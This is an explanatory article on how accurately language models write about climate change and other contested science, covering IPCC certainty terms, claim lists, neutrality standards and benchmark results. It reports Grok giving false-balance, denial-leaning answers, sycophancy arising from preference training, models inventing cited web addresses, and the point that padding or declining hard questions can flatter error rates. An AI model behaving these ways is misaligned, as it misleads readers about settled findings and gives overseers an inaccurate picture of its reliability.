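# How reliably language models write accurate, on-topic text about climate change and other contested science

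## What accurate and on-topic mean for a contested scientific subject

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to explain, summarise and argue about science, including publicly disputed subjects such as climate change, vaccines and evolution. A generated text about climate change may contain a false figure, mislead readers about what scientists know without saying anything false, or cover a different subject from the one requested. An accurate text cannot give a single answer to some climate questions, because scientists have not settled them or because the answer depends on what people value.

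### How a model turns a prompt into text

Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. To write, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. After "carbon dioxide traps", "heat" has a high probability and "music" almost none. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds, and no step checks whether the sentence is true. The output is accurate to the extent that training has made true continuations more probable than false ones. Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a wrong answer can look convincingly factual because the text comes from statistical patterns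 and not from understanding.

In a second stage of training, people compare answers, and developers adjust the model to make the kind of answer people preferred more likely. Many current systems also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, or search for documents and add them to the model's input, which is called retrieval.

The prompt is all the text the model has when it starts to write, including the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation and, in most products, a system prompt. The system prompt comes before the user's message and gives standing instructions from the company or person running the service, such as the model's role, tone, length or forbidden subjects. Users usually can't see it. Instructions can be very short. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) told each model that it was an expert on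 climate change communication and asked for a paragraph of three to four sentences. They used plain questions because most people ask that way and because answers vary widely with the prompting.

A single good output is weak evidence that a prompt works, because the same request can produce different texts. Most systems pick each token by a weighted random draw, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. One different word early on shifts the probabilities of everything after it. Outputs also vary because two products may run the same model under different system prompts, developers occasionally replace the model behind a product, and search results change from day to day.

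### Three kinds of drift

Factual drift occurs when generated text states something that the best evidence contradicts or does not support. For climate science, the usual reference is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 member countries that has scientists assess the published research. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), which summarizes the IPCC's latest volume on the physical science, puts global surface temperature in 2011–2020 at 1.09 °C above its 1850–1900 level. A generated paragraph that puts this warming at 2 °C has drifted factually.

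A text shows frame drift when its emphasis, certainty or position differs from what the source or the request called for, even if its facts are correct. For example, Allan and colleagues gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, under a very high emissions scenario. They added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists understand some ice-sheet processes poorly. A summary that opens with two metres and leaves the likely range to its last line changes the source's emphasis, even if every sentence is true. Leaving out the two metres can also be frame drift if the readers are planning a sea wall. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) encourages authors to report such unlikely outcomes, since risk depends on the consequence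 as well as the probability. It also warns that wording alone changes how people read a number; for example, a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

Subject drift occurs when a model writes about something other than the requested subject. For example, someone might ask for a paragraph on how warming affects hurricanes and get advice on preparing a house for a storm. Even if the advice is sound and well written, it is useless for the purpose.

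A checker looks for factual drift by comparing the text with the evidence, for subject drift by comparing it with the request, and for frame drift by comparing it with the source or the request, whichever was meant to set the frame. These comparisons can give conflicting results. Suppose a user asks for an opinion piece arguing that the sun has caused recent warming. Allan and colleagues put the likely contribution of all natural drivers, including the sun and volcanoes, to temperature change since 1850–1900 between −0.1 °C and +0.1 °C, so a piece that argues the requested position will have to misstate the evidence.

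Bulian and colleagues use finer categories, rating answers on five criteria. Accuracy covers whether findings are wrong or taken out of context, and specificity covers relevance to the reader's question, place and time. Completeness is whether an answer addresses every part of the question in enough depth. Uncertainty is how well it conveys scientists' agreement and confidence, and tone is how neutral or emotional it is. Low accuracy corresponds roughly to factual drift and low specificity to subject drift, while failures on the other three criteria mostly produce frame drift. Bulian and colleagues left open how to combine the ratings into one score, arguing that the right weights will depend on the use. For example, the faults that are acceptable in a school worksheet differ from those that are acceptable in a campaign speech.

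### What "contested" can mean

People call scientific subjects contested for largely unrelated reasons, and a writer can describe a subject accurately only if they know which reason applies.

Some findings are settled among scientists but disputed in politics. Allan and colleagues called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) lists the human contribution to climate change, the benefits of vaccines and the validity of evolution as well-established science on which people misunderstand or misrepresent the level of agreement. Organisations sometimes exaggerate disagreement to protect their income or ideology, and journalists may create false balance by giving a fringe view equal room. Public controversy is a poor guide to the evidence because it varies by region while the underlying science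 does not. The National Academies observe that climate change is controversial in the United States but not in Europe, and that the reverse is true of genetically modified food.

Other questions are open in the science itself, such as how the number of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, will change. Most studies project fewer of them worldwide, but some project more. In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC expressed medium confidence in a decrease or no change, and low confidence about the past trend because reliable data are lacking. Gao and Lin (2026), in *A common warming-dependent decline emerges from divergent projections of tropical cyclone frequency*, fed the output of 14 climate models into a statistical model of storm formation. For 2 °C of warming above the 1980–2014 average, the projections ranged from a fall of 21.9% to a rise of 10.3%. By fitting one relation between warming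 and storm numbers across all the projections, they narrowed this to a fall of between 2.5% and 9.1%. But the narrower range describes the average relation, and projections from individual climate models still differ in direction. It also rests on a single model of how storms form. An accurate text would report a probable decline and say that the question remains open.

Even within this subject, certainty varies. Allan and colleagues had high confidence that the proportion of the most intense cyclones will grow as the world warms, and that human-caused climate change increases the heavy rain cyclones bring. The statement "Climate change is making hurricanes worse" therefore combines claims that should be treated quite differently.

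Some choices, such as how fast to cut emissions, also depend on values. Science can estimate the effects of a faster or slower cut, but it cannot determine how much a present cost should weigh against a benefit to people not yet born. *IPCC: emissions cuts are about ethics as well as economics*, published by Eco-Business, discusses whether the welfare of future people should count for less because they will probably be richer, and how to compare costs across rich and poor societies. Two people can accept every figure in an IPCC report and still disagree on these questions. In a draft of the synthesis for its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC declined to determine which level of human interference with the climate is dangerous, because that would require value judgements. IISD's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) states the general rule that IPCC reports should be relevant to policy without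 prescribing it. A generated text that presents one rate of cuts as scientifically required is presenting a value judgement as a finding, even if every number in it is right.

### How the IPCC states certainty

The IPCC marks how certain a finding is with a fixed vocabulary called calibrated language, which has two main scales. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the rules in 2010, and IPCC authors followed them in both the Fifth and the Sixth Assessment.

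Confidence is a judgement in words about whether a finding is valid. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The level is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues limited low-confidence findings to matters of major concern, which explains why the two-metre sea-level rise appears in the summary.

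Likelihood expresses a probability in words, and authors use it when statistics, model results or expert judgement allow them to quantify that probability. The examples come from Allan and colleagues.

| Term | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | The upper ocean has warmed since the 1970s |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Human influence is the main driver of that warming |
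| Very likely | 90–100% | Human influence is the main driver of glacier retreat since the 1990s |
| Likely | 66–100% | The share of major tropical cyclones has grown over four decades |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Land and ocean together become a net source of carbon by 2100, in scenarios without net negative emissions |

The middle terms on the scale are "more likely than not" (above 50%), "about as likely as not" (33–66%) and "unlikely" (0–33%). The lowest are "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%).

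The IPCC's likelihood terms cover overlapping ranges. "Likely" means anywhere from 66 to 100 per cent, so a text that renders it as "a two-in-three chance" mistakes the bottom of the range for the middle. When nobody knows how likely an outcome is, authors describe the evidence and agreement directly instead of using "about as likely as not". Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding without qualifiers, as with human influence on warming. Adding "likely" to that finding makes it weaker than the source.

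In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes complaints that authors applied the IPCC's uncertainty vocabulary inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment, and that the distinctions between its three scales (confidence, likelihood, and evidence and agreement) remain unclear. The vocabulary is still the best available reference for judging whether a generated sentence overstates or understates certainty. The Sixth Assessment remains the latest complete one, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of the Seventh's physical-science volume for August to October 2026.

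### Why generated text drifts

One cause of inaccurate text is gaps in the model's training text. Training stops at some date, so later findings are missing unless retrieval supplies them. Local or specialised subjects may appear only a few times, or mostly in poor sources. The model still writes fluently about subjects its training text covered poorly, because some token always has the highest probability.

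Training on human preferences can also lead to inaccurate answers. If the people comparing answers tend to favour those that sound confident or agree with them, training makes such answers more likely, whether or not they are right. This can cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

The third is a request that doesn't state its aim. "Write something about climate change and hurricanes" does not specify the reader, the region, the position to take or how much uncertainty to include. The model fills these in with whatever was common in its training, but the person who asked may have had something else in mind. Schäfer and colleagues point out that text can be accurate on the core of climate science and still lean towards science-and-technology framings. If the person wanted the social or political side of the subject, this is frame drift, even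 if every fact is correct.

### What an error rate counts

A percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Suppose a hypothetical test has 20 conversations of five answers each, with ten factual claims in every answer, for a total of 100 answers and 1,000 claims. A checker finds 30 false claims, which appear in 20 answers across 12 conversations. The tester then disputes all 100 answers, and the model changes ten of them, six from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

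| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among all claims | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Conversations with at least one such answer | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Changed answers that went from right to wrong | 6 of 10 | 60% |

All four figures describe the same model on the same day. The six answers behind the last figure are 6% of all the answers and 7.5% of the 80 that were right to begin with, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds.

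Longer texts are also more likely to contain a false claim. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, then a text with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3% per claim, this is about 26% for a text of ten claims and about 70% for one of forty. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer texts are affected than the formula predicts, but the risk still grows with length. Padding answers with safe, obvious statements lowers a model's error rate per claim, and declining hard questions lowers its error rate per answer if the tester leaves refusals out of the count.

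Whether to measure errors per claim or per text depends on how the text will be used. An editor who will check every sentence can use the error rate per claim, but the share of texts with a serious error matters more to someone publishing a thousand texts unread.

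## Deciding what the text should say before generating it

To check a generated text for drift, a person must first decide what it should say. A claim list, written before generation, records each claim the text must make, how firmly to state it, and which source supports it. It also marks each claim as settled, uncertain or a matter of values. A model can suggest claims, but a person should open the sources and copy the findings from them, because a list that a model fills in without the sources can contain the same errors as the finished text.

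### Sorting the claims

The writer first splits the question into claims that could each be true or false separately. "Does climate change make hurricanes worse?" becomes claims about their rain, flooding, strength and number. For each claim, the writer looks for the latest assessment of the whole literature, since single studies often disagree. The writer then copies the assessment's certainty term unchanged. In climate science, this is usually a term from the IPCC's calibrated language.

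The source's wording determines whether a claim is marked as settled or uncertain. One workable rule is to mark a claim as settled if the source states it without a qualifier, gives it high confidence or rates it at least very likely, and to mark any weaker finding as uncertain. Another writer could draw the line elsewhere, so the list should keep the source's term next to the mark. Claims about what somebody ought to do are matters of values, even when evidence bears on them.

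The same method works for other subjects. "Childhood vaccines do not cause autism" is settled. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* treats vaccine safety as a familiar example of false balance. Quoting both sides about a risk that research has ruled out makes experts look divided when they aren't. "Shops should label genetically modified food" is a matter of values, because two people who agree that the food is safe can still disagree about what shoppers have a right to know. "New nuclear plants will be the cheapest way to replace coal power" is uncertain because it depends on construction costs, interest rates and the price of the alternatives, so the list should name a recent cost study for the relevant country.

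### A worked example on hurricanes

Suppose a writer needs a 200-word explainer for general readers on whether climate change makes hurricanes worse. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment supplies most of the claims. Its main finding on past storms is that major ones (Categories 3 to 5 on a five-step scale of wind speed) have likely become a larger share of all tropical cyclones over four decades.

The cause of that growth is less certain. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Errata* (2021) assigns medium confidence to the statement that natural variability alone cannot explain the change. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) page *Regional trends in extreme events in the IPCC 2021 report* gives the same statement without the qualifier. A writer who worked from the WMO page would therefore sound too sure, even though the source is reputable.

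The IPCC has low confidence that rain rates in tropical cyclones have already risen worldwide, because reliable data are lacking, but high confidence that they will rise. It also has high confidence that human-caused warming makes the rain heavier. That conclusion rests on physical understanding and studies of individual storms, so the lack of an established global trend doesn't contradict it.

The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Sectoral Fact Sheet Tourism* rates it very likely that peak wind speeds and the share of Category 4 and 5 storms will increase. The *ScienceBrief Review* (2021), a survey of research on tropical cyclones, reports no significant trend since 1900 in major hurricanes reaching land in the United States. Few such storms occur in any decade, so a modest trend could go undetected.

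| Claim | Mark | Certainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human influence has warmed the air and ocean | Settled | Unequivocal | Allan and colleagues |
| Human-caused warming makes the rain from these storms heavier | Settled | High confidence | Allan and colleagues |
| Higher seas, storm surge and heavy rain together may worsen coastal floods | Settled | High confidence | IPCC |
| The share of major storms has grown over four decades | Uncertain | Likely | IPCC |
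| Natural variability alone cannot explain that growth | Uncertain | Medium confidence | IPCC |
| The share of Category 4 and 5 storms will grow with warming | Settled | Very likely | IPCC |
| The total number of storms has changed over the long term | Uncertain | Low confidence in any trend | WMO |
| The total number will fall or stay the same | Uncertain | Medium confidence | IPCC |
| Major hurricanes reach the US coast no more often than in 1900 | Uncertain | No significant trend | *ScienceBrief Review* |
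| Governments should cut emissions faster | Values | None | None |

A text that follows this list could read:

> Climate change is making some hurricane dangers worse, but it probably won't make hurricanes more frequent. Human activity has warmed the air and the oceans, and scientists are highly confident that this warming makes the rain from hurricanes heavier. Higher seas also add to storm surges and can worsen coastal floods. Major hurricanes, with winds of at least 178 kilometres an hour, have probably become a larger share of hurricanes worldwide since about 1980. Scientists have medium confidence that natural swings in the climate can't explain this change alone. They expect the strongest storms to become an even larger share as warming continues. The total number of storms is less certain. Reliable records are too short to show a long-term trend, and most projections point to fewer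 hurricanes or about the same number. In the United States, the number of major hurricanes reaching land has shown no clear trend since 1900. People who accept all of this can still disagree about how fast to cut emissions and how much to spend on protecting coasts, because those choices depend on who bears the costs and how much weight people give to later generations.

The text is too short to include every relevant finding. The *ScienceBrief Review* notes that observations since the 1980s also suggest storms have become more likely to strengthen rapidly, and a text for coastal residents might include this instead of the sentence on US landfalls. The order of the sentences can cause frame drift. If the landfall sentence came first, readers would come away thinking that little had changed, even though every claim would still be correct.

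Before generating text, the writer should check the listed findings against other assessments and later work. The Hong Kong Observatory's *Global assessment* compares the Sixth Assessment's projections with a WMO task team's 2020 projections and finds them consistent. But the task team rated an increase in the share of very intense storms only "likely", so the list should say which assessment its likelihood term comes from. Gao and Lin's 2026 estimate of a modest decline in storm numbers fits the explainer's wording, but a single study doesn't justify moving that claim from uncertain to settled. The list will need another check when the IPCC publishes the physical-science volume of its Seventh Assessment.

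### Rival standards of neutrality

A list of claims doesn't settle how much space to give people who reject one of them, or whether to recommend a policy. Journalists have argued about both questions for decades and have arrived at different standards.

One standard is to state the scientific consensus plainly. Most readers can't weigh the evidence themselves, and the consensus is the best summary they can get. The Science Media Centre's *Balance in science reporting* argues that majority opinion reflects the work of thousands of scientists, while acknowledging that it changes over time. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that a balanced report misleads because readers who see a neutral account of two parties disagreeing about a fact infer that the evidence is about evenly split. Checking individual sentences won't catch this, because the writer never states it. PBS's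 *Avoiding False Equivalence*, written for American public broadcasters, gives the example of a story about a storm clean-up. If the story covers the effects of climate change, fairness does not require equal coverage for people who deny climate change.

Others would include minority views, because a consensus can be wrong and whoever decides which views to leave out has biases too. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2018) published a proposal to model political reporting on the jury trial, in which committed advocates for opposing positions present evidence and ordinary citizens reach a verdict. A jury doesn't depend on a supposedly neutral person to select the important facts. The comparison is weaker for a short explainer, because jurors hear days of evidence and cross-examination under a judge's rules, while someone reading 200 words gets two assertions and no way to test either.

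Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* proposes a compromise in which reporters still describe contrasting views accurately, but also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie and tell the audience. This answers much of the objection to balanced reporting, provided the statement about the evidence appears next to the minority view.

A different standard is to report the science but take no side on policy. Knowing how the atmosphere works doesn't qualify a scientist, or a company that trains language models, to decide how much one generation owes the next. The IPCC follows a similar rule in its reports. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post, argues that models should separate empirical claims from value judgements instead of vaguely presenting both sides. A model can then say which policy follows if the reader values a particular outcome. But even text that recommends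 no policy can favour one through its choice of facts. An explainer that describes only flood damage makes emissions cuts look more attractive than one that also covers the cost of those cuts.

These standards change different parts of the hurricane explainer:

| Standard | On the growing share of major storms | On what to do |
|---|---|---|
| State the consensus | "Scientists have medium confidence that natural swings in the climate can't explain this change alone." | "Cutting emissions would limit further warming." |
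| Give minority views room | Adds: "Critics say the records begin in an unusually quiet period, which may exaggerate the trend." | "Some people would spend on sea walls first, others on cutting emissions." |
| Take no side on policy | Same as the consensus version | "People who accept all of this can still disagree about how fast to cut emissions." |

The critics' sentence in the second row comes from a real dispute. Heins, in *Climate Expert*, reposted an argument that global hurricane data begin in 1980, midway through more than a decade of very low activity, so almost any trend measured from then will rise. The argument is somewhat persuasive because the IPCC has only medium confidence in the claim it disputes. It is stronger against counts of storms than against the share of major ones, since a quiet period lowers that share only if major storms decline proportionally more than the others.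 A longer explainer could reasonably include both the objection and this reply.

The best standard depends on the claim. The writer states settled claims plainly, gives serious minority views space on uncertain ones, and takes no side on matters of values. Giving the same space to the view that recent warming is natural would be false balance, because the IPCC finds that natural drivers contributed almost nothing to it. One text can use all three standards, and the marks on the claim list show where each applies.

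*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) proposes testing neutrality by asking readers. It defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping approval balanced between them. In a study, 7,434 participants gave 208,152 evaluations of AI answers on 20 issues. Some answers won high approval from both sides even where the sides disagreed strongly about the issue. This is encouraging for texts about climate policy, but approval is the wrong measure for factual claims, since readers may approve of a text because it leaves out a finding they dislike.

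Any of these standards needs detailed rules before a checker can apply it consistently. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, uses named rules with examples for neutrality on US politics, drawn from norms in journalism and government. It acknowledges that reasonable people could draw the lines differently. Someone commissioning a large batch of climate texts must also decide where to draw the lines, and should write the rules down before reading the drafts.

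### Grok's "both sides" answers

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began answering questions about climate change differently from its competitors. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University who had tested AI models for years, asked it whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. Grok cited the risks that the US agencies NOAA and NASA had described, then set them against the claims of people who downplay those risks. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, a reprint of an E&E News article, describes how a reporter then asked Grok the same question three times.

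Grok's first answer called climate change a serious threat whose immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". Its second said that "Neither 'we're all gonna die' nor 'it's all a hoax' holds up". Its third stressed that the planet would survive and that the most immediate risks were to people, infrastructure and vulnerable species, which many scientists would accept. Grok also cited Bjørn Lomborg's argument that adapting is cheaper than drastic emissions cuts. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes and referred to wide recognition or a scientific consensus.

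Dessler observed that earlier versions of Grok had not answered this way and that many of Grok 3's arguments were familiar denial talking points. In *What We're Up Against*, Branch quotes Dessler's speculation that xAI had specifically programmed Grok 3 to give a "both sides" response. Grok's explanation to the reporter was that xAI had taken steps to make it politically neutral, which could amplify minority views. This is weak evidence because a model can generate a plausible account of its training without any record of it. xAI did not respond to E&E News's request for comment, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

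The answers handled some claims well and others badly. Whether a threat is urgent depends partly on how much people care about later harm, so it was reasonable for Grok to mention perspective. Lomborg's position concerns policy, where opposing views belong. But the second answer created false balance on a settled claim by pairing an exaggeration with outright denial, as though the evidence lay halfway between them. ChatGPT's answer was sound on the science but added that "Urgent action is required to mitigate emissions and adapt to its impacts". A writer who wanted no side taken on policy would have had to remove that recommendation.

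Théo Alves Da Costa, president of the French nonprofit Data for Good, told E&E News that Grok produced misleading claims about 10% of the time and that no other major model did this. The claims included appeals to solar cycles and conspiracy stories about the IPCC. The article doesn't give the number of questions he asked or specify whether the 10% is a share of answers or of claims, so it is stronger evidence of a difference between Grok and its rivals than of the exact rate.

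xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. Published prompts let outsiders see a model's standing instructions, but not what training has changed, and Dessler's suspicion could concern either. Later tests of Grok's politics point in different directions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some that place Grok among the left-leaning majority of models, and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. These tests concern politics in general, and a model's general leaning doesn't determine its answer about warming. Anyone planning to use Grok for climate text should put Dessler's question to the current version several times, along with a few questions about causes.

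### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version, organised around five values, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of these values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old.

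OpenAI's October 2025 version gave detailed instructions for disputed subjects (OpenAI, 2025). Models should answer factual questions from reliable evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On subjects with several perspectives, they should give the strongest arguments for each and divide attention according to how widely each is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. On moral questions, they should generally give context without taking a stance. Where no valid opposing view exists, they should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality". These instructions are close to the division between settled, uncertain and value claims, and Grok's second answer would have broken them.

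These rules are defaults that a user or developer can change. The October 2025 version also told models to argue for any position on the spectrum of opinion when asked. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity, so that a shift in factual stance stays visible. OpenAI also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover other companies' products that run on its models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a question that assumes hurricanes have doubled in number.

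OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its published rules. Training can lag behind the rules or teach behaviour that contradicts them, so a writer still has to check the output.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a test of political even-handedness that other researchers now use. *Clash of Languages* (2026) describes the method. A tester writes a pro request and a con request on the same topic and gives both to the model. A judge model compares the two responses for even-handedness. It then grades each response separately for compliance, on five levels from full help to refusal, and for hedging, which covers caveats, statements of uncertainty and opposing arguments. The tester subtracts the pro score from the con score, so a positive hedging gap means that the model hedged more on the con side. For example, a model that scored 1 for hedging on an essay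 in favour of a carbon tax and 3 on an essay against it would have a gap of +2.

The test suits questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon. On a settled claim, a gap of zero would be a fault, because a model asked for one essay saying that humans caused recent warming and another saying that they did not should add more caveats to the second. A buyer who uses a neutrality score to choose a model for climate text should first check whether the test topics were policies or facts.

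### What the US government asks of the models it buys

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into the output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second condition by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The order does not regulate the models that companies sell to other customers.

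The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma but doesn't mention climate change or set a test for deciding when a statement is ideological. Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the order's conditions into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every new contract for a language model must address both principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles.

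Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts on how the model responds when information is incomplete or open to interpretation, and results from tests that use paired political prompts. The instructions lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends them. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on October 20, 2026. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reports that the Pentagon's memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory.

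The hurricane explainer above fits both principles because it states the settled findings, describes the uncertainty in the others and recommends no policy. Leaving out human influence to appear neutral would conflict with truth-seeking. A closing call for faster emissions cuts would be harder to defend under the second principle if the developer had built it in without disclosure. The order does allow such a call when a user asks for an essay arguing for faster cuts.

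## How often models get climate facts and references right

The best models now answer roughly nine in ten basic climate questions correctly. They are less reliable when they have to supply references, recall figures for a particular place or work out an answer that isn't in their training text.

### Fluent but thin answers in 2023

In September and October 2023, Bulian and colleagues put 300 questions to seven models. They took 100 from popular US Google searches, rewrote 100 climate myths as questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 generate 100 from Wikipedia articles. Three raters with relevant education scored each answer on eight dimensions. Four covered how well the answer reads (style, clarity, linguistic correctness and tone), and four covered how well it conveys the science (accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty). The table gives average scores out of 5 for three of the models.

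| Dimension | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.54 | 4.35 | 4.36 |
| Clarity | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.39 |
| Linguistic correctness | 4.58 | 4.38 | 4.41 |
| Tone | 3.06 | 3.26 | 3.37 |
| Accuracy | 3.48 | 3.67 | 3.81 |
| Specificity | 2.71 | 3.13 | 3.15 |
| Completeness | 2.26 | 2.61 | 2.73 |
| Uncertainty | 2.05 | 2.21 | 2.55 |

ChatGPT's answers were the best written of the seven models', with the highest scores for style, clarity and correct language. It was still one of the weaker models, and it scored lowest for completeness and expressing uncertainty.

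Most of the faults were omissions. Raters noted that uncertainty was missing in 88% of their ratings of ChatGPT's answers, wanted more detail in 80%, and marked information as incorrect in only 3%. For GPT-4 the figures were 77%, 61% and 4%. Frame drift was therefore much more common than factual drift. Answers of three or four sentences have little room for detail, but the models also wasted space. Asked whether an ice age is coming, one model answered no, then listed heatwaves, rising seas and changing rainfall.

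These scores depend heavily on the critiques that raters saw with each answer. GPT-4 wrote the critiques with the help of passages from Wikipedia. When other raters scored GPT-4's answers without critiques, accuracy rose from 3.67 to 4.49 and completeness from 2.61 to 4.32. To test whether the critiques pointed to real faults, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 examples with known faults. A majority of the three raters caught 77% of the faults with critiques and 60% without. But a mistaken critique could also lead a rater to mark down a sound answer. Uncertainty was the weakest dimension with or without critiques, and GPT-4 scored only 3.38 on it without them.

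### Leading models against PhD-level writers

Two years later, a partly overlapping team tested newer models on a harder task. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, built from questions that users had typed into ChatClimate, a climate chatbot. It has about 30 questions on each of six topics, which range from extreme weather to climate finance. About 36% of the questions have answers in authoritative sources, another 35% need technical knowledge, and scientists still debate the remaining 29%. For example, one user asked how the CESM1 Large Ensemble works and which climate models it contains.

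The models could write up to 500 words per answer and had to support every key point with a reference and a working web address. They had no web search, so everything they wrote, including the addresses, came from training.

To decide what a good answer should contain, the researchers recruited 40 academics, mostly PhD students and postdocs, and 17 people who run public workshops on IPCC reports. Each participant edited drafts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, using web search. Participants then made 8,654 comparisons between pairs of answers, without judging their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, used the comparisons to draft a rubric for each question, listing the points a good answer must cover and the common mistakes. Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in IPCC or US national assessments, then revised the rubrics. They found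 the drafts impressive but sometimes overconfident, and too ready to accept a question's premise. Some lacked important details, such as scenarios in which warming temporarily exceeds a target before falling back.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged 4,147 contests among answers from six models and the best human-edited answer to each question. The academics judged 1,976 contests among the top five. The senior scientists rejudged a sample of 72 contests on which Gemini and the academics had disagreed.

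The results are Elo scores, a rating system from chess that summarizes each competitor's wins and losses as a single number. On the usual scale, a competitor with a lead of *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead about 76%.

| Source of the answer | Judge model | Academics | Senior scientists | Academics, knowledge only |
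|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 | 975 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 | 1067 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 | 1078 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 | 970 |
| Person editing Gemini 2.5 Flash | 945 | 1015 | 910 | 831 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did well with every group of graders. The judge model ranked GPT-5 first, while the academics ranked it last. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the academics had got used to Gemini's style while editing its drafts. The academics also marked GPT-5 down for lacking images, which mattered less to the senior scientists. On knowledge alone, the academics preferred all four models to the human-edited answers. This result is the best support for the study's conclusion that leading models match or exceed people at PhD level on climate questions.

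The comparison supports a narrower conclusion. The human answers started as drafts by a weaker model, and the editors may have left much of the text unchanged. Huebscher and colleagues observe that raters scored the workshop leaders' answers higher than the academics', and that the leaders searched more and added more evidence. An expert writing from scratch with plenty of time might do better than either group. The senior scientists' scores also have margins of error of more than 100 points because they are based on only 72 contests.

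More fundamentally, Elo scores rank answers without measuring how many claims are false, so the best of five answers can still contain an error. Huebscher and colleagues took the models' similar ranking on settled, technical and open questions as a sign that difficulty has no marked effect on quality. But the ranking could stay the same even if every model did worse on open questions.

### Made-up references and images

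The same answers contained many hallucinated references, meaning citations or web addresses that the model had made up. Huebscher and colleagues tested whether the addresses led to existing pages and found that models had invented between 10% and roughly 25% of them. OpenAI o3 had the highest rate. Claude Opus 4.1 had the lowest and gave the most references.

If errors are independent, an answer with ten references has a 65% chance of containing at least one false address at the 10% rate, and a 94% chance at the 25% rate.

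A model can explain a subject correctly and still get its references wrong. Its training data may include thousands of documents that explain, in many different wordings, why warm air holds more water vapour, and the model can give a correct explanation in new wording. A web address must be reproduced exactly, but it may have appeared in the training data only once or never. The model still generates a string that looks like an address, and one wrong character is enough to break the link.

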